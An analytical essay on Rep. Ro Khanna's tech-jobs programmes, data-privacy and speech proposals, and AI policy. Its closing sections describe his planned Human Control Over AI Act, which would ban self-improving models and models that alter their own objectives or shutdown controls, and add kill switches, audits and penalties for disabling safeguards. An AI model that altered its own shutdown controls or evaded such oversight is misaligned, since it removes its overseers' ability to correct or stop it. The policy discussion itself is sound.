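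With so many applicants, Interapt could have chosen trainees by lottery from everyone who passed the test, then compared them two years later with those not chosen. If 39% of the trainees (21 out of 54) and 10% of those not chosen had tech jobs by then, the course would have added about 16 jobs, and the cost per job would rise from $94,000 to roughly $125,000. If hardly any of those not chosen had found tech work, the cost per job would stay at about $94,000.

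The economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed similar trials of several other American programmes that screened applicants and trained them for one industry, and found large, lasting increases in earnings. These findings support Khanna's training proposals better than the evidence from either of his two towns does, but the programmes mostly ran in cities, where graduates could apply to many employers.

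TechWise, a free course that Khanna launched in 2022 with Google and the training company TalentSprint, would need the same kind of test. It takes people who are already in college, and some would have got tech jobs without it, so a high placement rate alone would be weak evidence that the course helped.

### Entry-level tech jobs since the book

The programme also depends on having enough jobs for the people it trains. Khanna told a Washington Post columnist in early 2021 that technology provided about 12 million jobs and would provide 25 million within five years (by 2025, in the book). The whole US economy added roughly 15 million payroll jobs over those five years, many of them replacing jobs lost in the pandemic, so tech would have had to account for most of the growth to add the 13 million he predicted.

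The number of digital jobs didn't come close to Khanna's forecast of 25 million on any narrow count. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis put the digital economy at 8.9 million jobs in 2022, well below his starting figure. A broader count that includes shop and hospital staff who use digital tools could reach 25 million, but by that measure the country probably already had 25 million digital jobs when he made the forecast.

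It is less clear whether beginners can still get these jobs. Khanna now says AI is one reason that young Americans are struggling to find work. In Grabien's *Rep. Khanna Calls for AI 'Federal Jobs Program'*, a clip from an appearance at Stanford with Bernie Sanders, he cites a Stanford study as showing that young people in AI-exposed jobs have "16% less of a chance of getting these jobs". If he meant the work of the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, his description is loose, because they measure how many young people hold such jobs, not an applicant's odds. Their August 2026 paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. It did not find that AI was causing widespread job losses.

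Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, November 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). The Canadian result is a reason for caution, because anyone who studies only the exposed jobs could mistake a general hiring slump for an effect of AI.

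Fortune (2026) called the effect on young workers mixed because US youth unemployment had fallen from a peak of 9.2% in 2025 to 7.6% in April 2026. But that rate covers all jobs, so it could fall even while junior programming jobs disappeared.

Khanna's plan depends on companies hiring beginners with short certificates, who compete with computer science graduates for junior posts. AI coding tools are good at the small, well-defined tasks that companies used to give to beginners. If companies want fewer graduates for that work, they have even less reason to hire someone in Paintsville with a nine-month certificate. This is an inference, because these studies look at young workers as a group and not at people who retrain at 40, as Hughes did. But it conflicts with Khanna's 2022 forecast that AI would leave plenty of work for people with nine months' training.

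### From coding to factories and trade schools

Khanna had started to talk less about coding before AI gave him much reason to. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, he told union members in Burlington, Iowa, "We have to make stuff in America again". He called this a "new economic patriotism", Iowa Starting Line reported. The appeal was partly political, since he expected Donald Trump to run again and thought Democrats needed a simple message about jobs.

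Khanna's best example was Intel's planned chip plant near Columbus, Ohio. In an article for Fox News, he wrote that Intel would invest $20 billion there and that the plant's 3,000 jobs would pay an average salary of $135,000, more than double the area's median household income. "These are not coding jobs," he added. But each job would require nearly $7 million of investment, so very few towns can hope for a plant like this.

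Intel planned to start production at its factory near Columbus in 2025. In February 2025 it moved the start to 2030 or 2031, and that July it said it would slow construction further. A factory is harder to abandon than a rented office, but people near Columbus who trained for those jobs are, much like the students in Jefferson, waiting on one company's decision.

By 2026 Khanna was relying much more on government as the employer. In February he and Sanders published a seven-point AI agenda that included investment in trade and technical schools. In April he called for a new social contract in *AI for the People* (Khanna, 2026). As New India Abroad described it that month, his "New Economic Patriotism" plan includes a federal jobs programme modelled on the Works Progress Administration (WPA), a national bank to finance industries such as semiconductors, and an expansion of trade schools with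 a target of 1,000 new ones. The WPA, a New Deal agency, employed about 8.5 million people between 1935 and 1943. The Washington Examiner's *Ro Khanna pushes Medicare for all, free college, free trade school agenda* (2026) reported that his agenda would make trade school free for young people.

There is some demand for skilled trades. A manager at a steel plant where robots now load the furnace said, in a Post-Gazette article carried by Mahoning Matters, that the company struggles to find electricians and mechanics. Trades also suit Khanna's concern with place, because every town needs someone to do its wiring. But a software developer in Paintsville who works for GE Appliances brings in money from outside, whereas an electrician who wires local houses depends mostly on what the neighbours can afford. A struggling town can support only so many electricians unless a factory or the government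 also spends money there.

A federal jobs programme would bring in outside money, but a million jobs at $40,000 a year would cost $40 billion annually in wages alone. The $10,000 tax credit in Khanna's book would have cost $10 billion for a million hires, and only once if it was a single payment.

Conservatives object to the whole approach. Bolt (2026), in *Ro Khanna Says the Threat of AI Demands 'America's Next New Deal'*, answered Khanna with a call for free markets. In 2017, Nick Loris, a Heritage Foundation economist, made a more specific argument about Interapt. He told Bolar that companies that need workers should pay to train them, and that federal money becomes a crutch that keeps schemes going whatever their results. His argument fits Paintsville rather well, because Interapt got paid for running the course whether or not it hired the graduates. It would probably have chosen and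 taught students differently if its own money had been at stake.

It fits trade schools less well. A steel company that trains an electrician may lose that person to a rival a year later, so companies tend to train fewer people than they collectively need. Few people earning $10 an hour can pay for the training themselves.

The free-market objection is strongest against the federal jobs programme. Roosevelt set up the WPA when about a fifth of American workers had no job, so it took few workers away from private employers. With youth unemployment at 7.6%, a programme on that scale would compete for some of the workers the steel plant can't find. Khanna replies that the country shouldn't wait for AI to cause another Depression before it acts. That is a reason to have a programme ready, but it doesn't settle how many people the government should hire before the jobs have gone.

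## Who should control technology

In its second half, Khanna's book moves from people's share in the digital economy as workers to their say in it as citizens. A software job in Paintsville gives someone an income from technology but no influence over what a platform does with their data or which posts it shows their neighbours. Khanna wants people to have both the income and the influence, because his idea of dignity includes agency.

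Khanna also worries that struggling towns think badly of the tech industry. Napsha objects that "image is not the problem" and that technology has contributed to so many political problems that everybody is now disaffected. That is a fair criticism of the jobs programme on its own, since hiring 30 coders in Iowa wouldn't change how any company treats its users, though the proposals in the second half of the book would.

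### The Internet Bill of Rights

Khanna drew up the Internet Bill of Rights in 2018 with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, as a set of principles for future laws. Companies would have to get people's consent before collecting their personal data (an opt-in rule), keep the data secure, and tell people promptly about any breach. People could find out what a company does with their data and have it deleted. In the book, Khanna extends deletion to abusive content, except where the First Amendment protects someone's right to post it.

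His example of a product that meets these standards is the Covid tracing system that Apple and Google built. It worked only for people who switched it on, and it kept the record of their contacts on their own phones. The opt-in design also had a drawback, because tracing needs a lot of people to take part and many Americans never did.

Khanna writes that collecting data for targeted advertising or for recommending content "poses a threat to our dignity". Atkinson replies that beer commercials during football games must then be a threat too. He adds that platforms generally don't sell their customers' data, and that an advertiser learns only that its ad is reaching someone likely to click on it. He is right about what the advertiser learns, but a broadcaster shows every viewer the same beer commercial and doesn't need a file on each of them to do so. Khanna objects to the file, which the platform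 keeps even if it never sells it. Many people seem to share his objection. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask users for permission to track them. Most users refused, and Meta expected the change to reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion.

Atkinson also argues that the book's rules for companies would hurt innovation, and here the evidence is more on his side. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied Google's app store after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018. They found that about a third of the apps disappeared and that launches of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps were probably no great loss, but others might have become popular. Exempting small developers would reduce the damage, though Atkinson dislikes exemptions of that kind in employment law. (ITIF, his think tank, receives money from large tech companies.)

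The Bill of Rights also includes net neutrality, the rule that internet providers may not block or slow particular websites or charge them for priority. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017. Khanna suggests that Congress give the agency the power to regulate providers as "common carriers", which, like telephone companies, must serve everyone on equal terms. Later events support his view that net neutrality needs a law. The FCC restored the rules in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, ruling that the agency lacked the authority.

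These rights are of little use to a child without a computer. Khanna proposes a $5 billion fund over five years to provide laptops for the 11 million students who lack one. That is about $450 each, enough for a basic model.

None of the main rights had become general federal law by the end of 2025. Congress considered broad privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 and passed neither. Its closest step toward a right to deletion was the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent. About 20 states, including California, have their own privacy laws. Most of these laws let people see and delete their data, but users usually have to opt out of targeted advertising themselves.

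### Speech and public argument

Khanna wants government to regulate speech less than data. He proposes a law requiring platforms to take down a post once a court finds that it incites, threatens or solicits violence. For other hateful or misleading posts, he wants each platform to set up an independent board to advise it on what to stop promoting.

Nussbaum, in The Nation, calls Khanna "appropriately cautious" about government intervention and notes that he consulted two libertarians, Eugene Volokh and Nadine Strossen, instead of people on the left who want tighter limits. She isn't an independent judge, because she donated to Khanna and commented on drafts. But he is cautious about intervention, since under the court-order rule neither a politician nor a company would decide which posts are illegal.

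The law would work slowly, though. After a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of his video in 24 hours. No court could rule on individual posts at that speed, so the law would mostly help with threats that stay online for weeks, such as those in a campaign against one person.

Khanna also avoids Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Napsha treats the omission mainly as a sign that Khanna is more interested in imagining a new world, but it is a bigger problem because Section 230 may block court orders to remove posts. In 2018 California's Supreme Court cancelled an order for Yelp, the review site, to remove reviews that a lower court had found defamatory, and the lead opinion relied on Section 230. Congress could write an exception for posts that a court finds to incite violence,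 but Khanna would have to say how far it should go, including whether it should cover only the original post or every copy.

Facebook already had a board like the ones Khanna describes. It began hearing cases in 2020 and could overrule the company on individual posts but not on general policies. In January 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, loosened its hate-speech rules and ended its American fact-checking programme, and the board later criticised the company for acting hastily. A voluntary board has only the powers the company gives it. Khanna accepts that weakness because the alternative is government deciding which lawful speech deserves an audience.

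Khanna's more ambitious proposal is for tech companies and governments to create online town meetings. The idea comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that public opinion improves when people have to give reasons and answer objections, and that better opinion leads to better decisions. Social media instead rewards things like speed and outrage, so Khanna wants platforms designed to bring different communities together to argue respectfully.

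There is some evidence that this can work. In 2006 the political scientist Michael Neblo and colleagues arranged online sessions in which members of the House discussed immigration with their constituents. Participants learned more about the issue than a comparison group. But the sessions were small and had a moderator. It's much harder to persuade millions of people to leave a feed they enjoy for a meeting about zoning, and the angriest people may be the least likely to come.

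### Competition and workers at large tech firms

Competition affects whether users' consent is meaningful. If all your friends use one network, refusing its terms means losing touch with them. The Internet Bill of Rights therefore includes a right to move personal data between networks and to choose among several affordable services. Khanna supports stronger antitrust enforcement and has said that regulators should not have let Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp. Nussbaum calls the book's antitrust discussion "somewhat technical".

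Khanna's criticism of large tech firms as employers is easier to follow. He thinks Amazon treats its workers unfairly and supports a minimum wage of $15 an hour. He also wants any public company worth at least a billion dollars that pays workers less than $15 an hour to pay for those workers' public benefits, such as Medicaid.

Atkinson supports the $15 minimum but points out that Amazon already pays it and that small shops often pay less. He asks why a company worth $999 million should escape the charge. The charge may also fail to raise the lowest wages. Suppose a full-time worker receives $6,000 a year in benefits. If the worker earns $14 an hour, raising the wage to $15 costs the company $2,080, so it would do that. If the worker earns $10 an hour, the raise costs $10,400, and the company would do better to pay the $6,000 or to avoid hiring people likely to need benefits, such as single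 parents. A minimum wage for every employer has neither problem, which makes it the better of Khanna's two proposals.

Khanna would also require Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees. Atkinson objects that most drivers prefer part-time work and that many drive for both companies, and he asks which company would pay for their benefits. Each could pay in proportion to the hours a driver spends on its trips, much as two shops that share a part-time assistant each owe payroll tax on the wages they pay. It would be harder to divide the time a driver spends waiting with both apps open.

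### From funding AI to restricting it

In the book, Khanna wanted the federal government to spend $25 billion a year on artificial intelligence, and Atkinson praised this as a way to stay ahead of China. By 2026 Khanna was talking much more about who would control the technology. In an article for Fox News, he asked whether the future would be "only for the tech lords or for all of us".

Some of the limits Khanna wants on technology are meant to protect jobs. "I am not for driverless trucks," he said on the tour where he promoted his federal jobs plan, according to Mahoning Matters' *In steel country, Silicon Valley's Ro Khanna pitches AI safeguards*. He said the trucks would put 4 million people out of work. That figure looks too high for long-distance trucking. The country has a little over two million heavy-truck drivers, so the figure must include many delivery van drivers.

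Atkinson had already argued against this kind of limit in his review of the book. Khanna had defended the $15 wage against the complaint that it would lead companies to replace workers with machines, and Atkinson told progressives to celebrate automation because it makes higher wages possible. The steel plant where robots load the furnace supports Atkinson's view. That work used to leave people's gloves smoking, and few would want a law to bring the job back. Truck driving is different mainly because so many people do it, which is a reason to slow the change and help drivers find other work, but a weaker reason to ban driverless trucks permanently.

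In December 2026 Khanna went further and said that Congress must regulate and tax AI to stop it wiping out jobs and increasing inequality. Prokerala's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* does not specify a rate or what he would tax. A tax on AI companies' profits could pay for retraining but would barely affect an employer's decision to replace someone, whereas a tax on using AI would affect that decision but might have to be very high. If software does for $20,000 what a worker does for $50,000, the tax would have to reach 150% to make their costs equal.

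### The Human Control Over AI Act

Khanna's most far-reaching proposal is a planned AI safety bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which he summarized for CNBC in September 2026. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban AI models that recursively improve themselves, with each version helping to build a better one. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity.

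A new federal agency would license the training and release of advanced models. Independent auditors would work inside every leading AI company and report directly to the agency. The agency would also set standards for test environments and kill switches, and regulate the advanced chips the companies use. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly released an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Insurance suits ordinary damage, such as a hacked hospital, better than the extinction risk Khanna cites, because no insurer could pay claims after an extinction.

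The definition of self-improvement may be the hardest part to draft. Engineers already use AI to write code for the next model. A ban that covers this would halt much of the industry's research, but if a person's signature on each change is enough to avoid the ban, companies could comply without slowing down.

As of 29 September the bill was still a plan. Earlier that month, Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that only a different bill had a chance before 2027. Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting that other bill.

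Khanna said he based his own bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than what AI executives wanted. That makes the bill less likely to suit the companies. But it would give power to officials and auditors, and its reported terms include nothing like the town meetings where Khanna had hoped citizens would take part in decisions.

### Voluntary agreements and the race with China

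The day after CNBC published its report, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Bolt (2026), in *Ro Khanna Says You Can’t Trust Tech Billionaires*, defended it by arguing that it doesn't require anyone to trust the companies. The outside audits give this argument some support, but each company chooses its own auditor and faces no legal penalty for ignoring the findings.

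Khanna told the Bucks County Beacon that "we can't have a voluntary regime". He compared AI with aviation, saying he feels safe on a United flight because the airline has to obey strict rules. This is a change from the book, in which he left platforms to set up their own boards. The two positions are compatible, because the First Amendment restricts how government can regulate speech but is a much smaller obstacle to requiring a kill switch. The aviation comparison is less convincing, because air safety rules draw on decades of crash investigations, while an AI agency would have to regulate systems that nobody has built yet.

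For that reason, some supporters of oversight want it to be more flexible. The office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district borders Khanna's, published an opinion piece proposing that a federal centre identify the industry's best safety practices and raise the standard as they improve. Companies that met the standard would gain protection from liability under state law. The standard would adapt faster than a fixed rule, but it could only be as good as the industry's best company, and a company willing to risk lawsuits could ignore it.

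The other main objection is that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. Trump said there would be no "second place" in AI, and he didn't want to cooperate much with China because America was "leading by a lot". But with a big lead, the United States could impose a temporary ban and still stay ahead.

Khanna argues that neither the United States nor China wins if people lose control of AI. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) reports that he asked three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, about their plans for self-improving systems and whether they would accept independent inspections. They had ignored his earlier request to join American companies in slowing down. He said such refusals strengthened the case for a binding treaty. He wants the treaty to include a global pause on self-improving AI, mandatory audits and a way to verify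 that China complies.

He has also conceded part of his opponents' case. In the December speech, he called losing the AI race "an economic and national security nightmare" and said that Congress couldn't regulate and tax AI if Chinese models became the default. He admitted that a comprehensive treaty was unlikely soon with Trump in office. Until there is one, his bill would stop self-improvement only in the United States. A ban of a few months might shrink the American lead only slightly, but a new agency could easily need a year to hire staff and write its first rules. Stan's account of the bill mentions no deadline for the agency.
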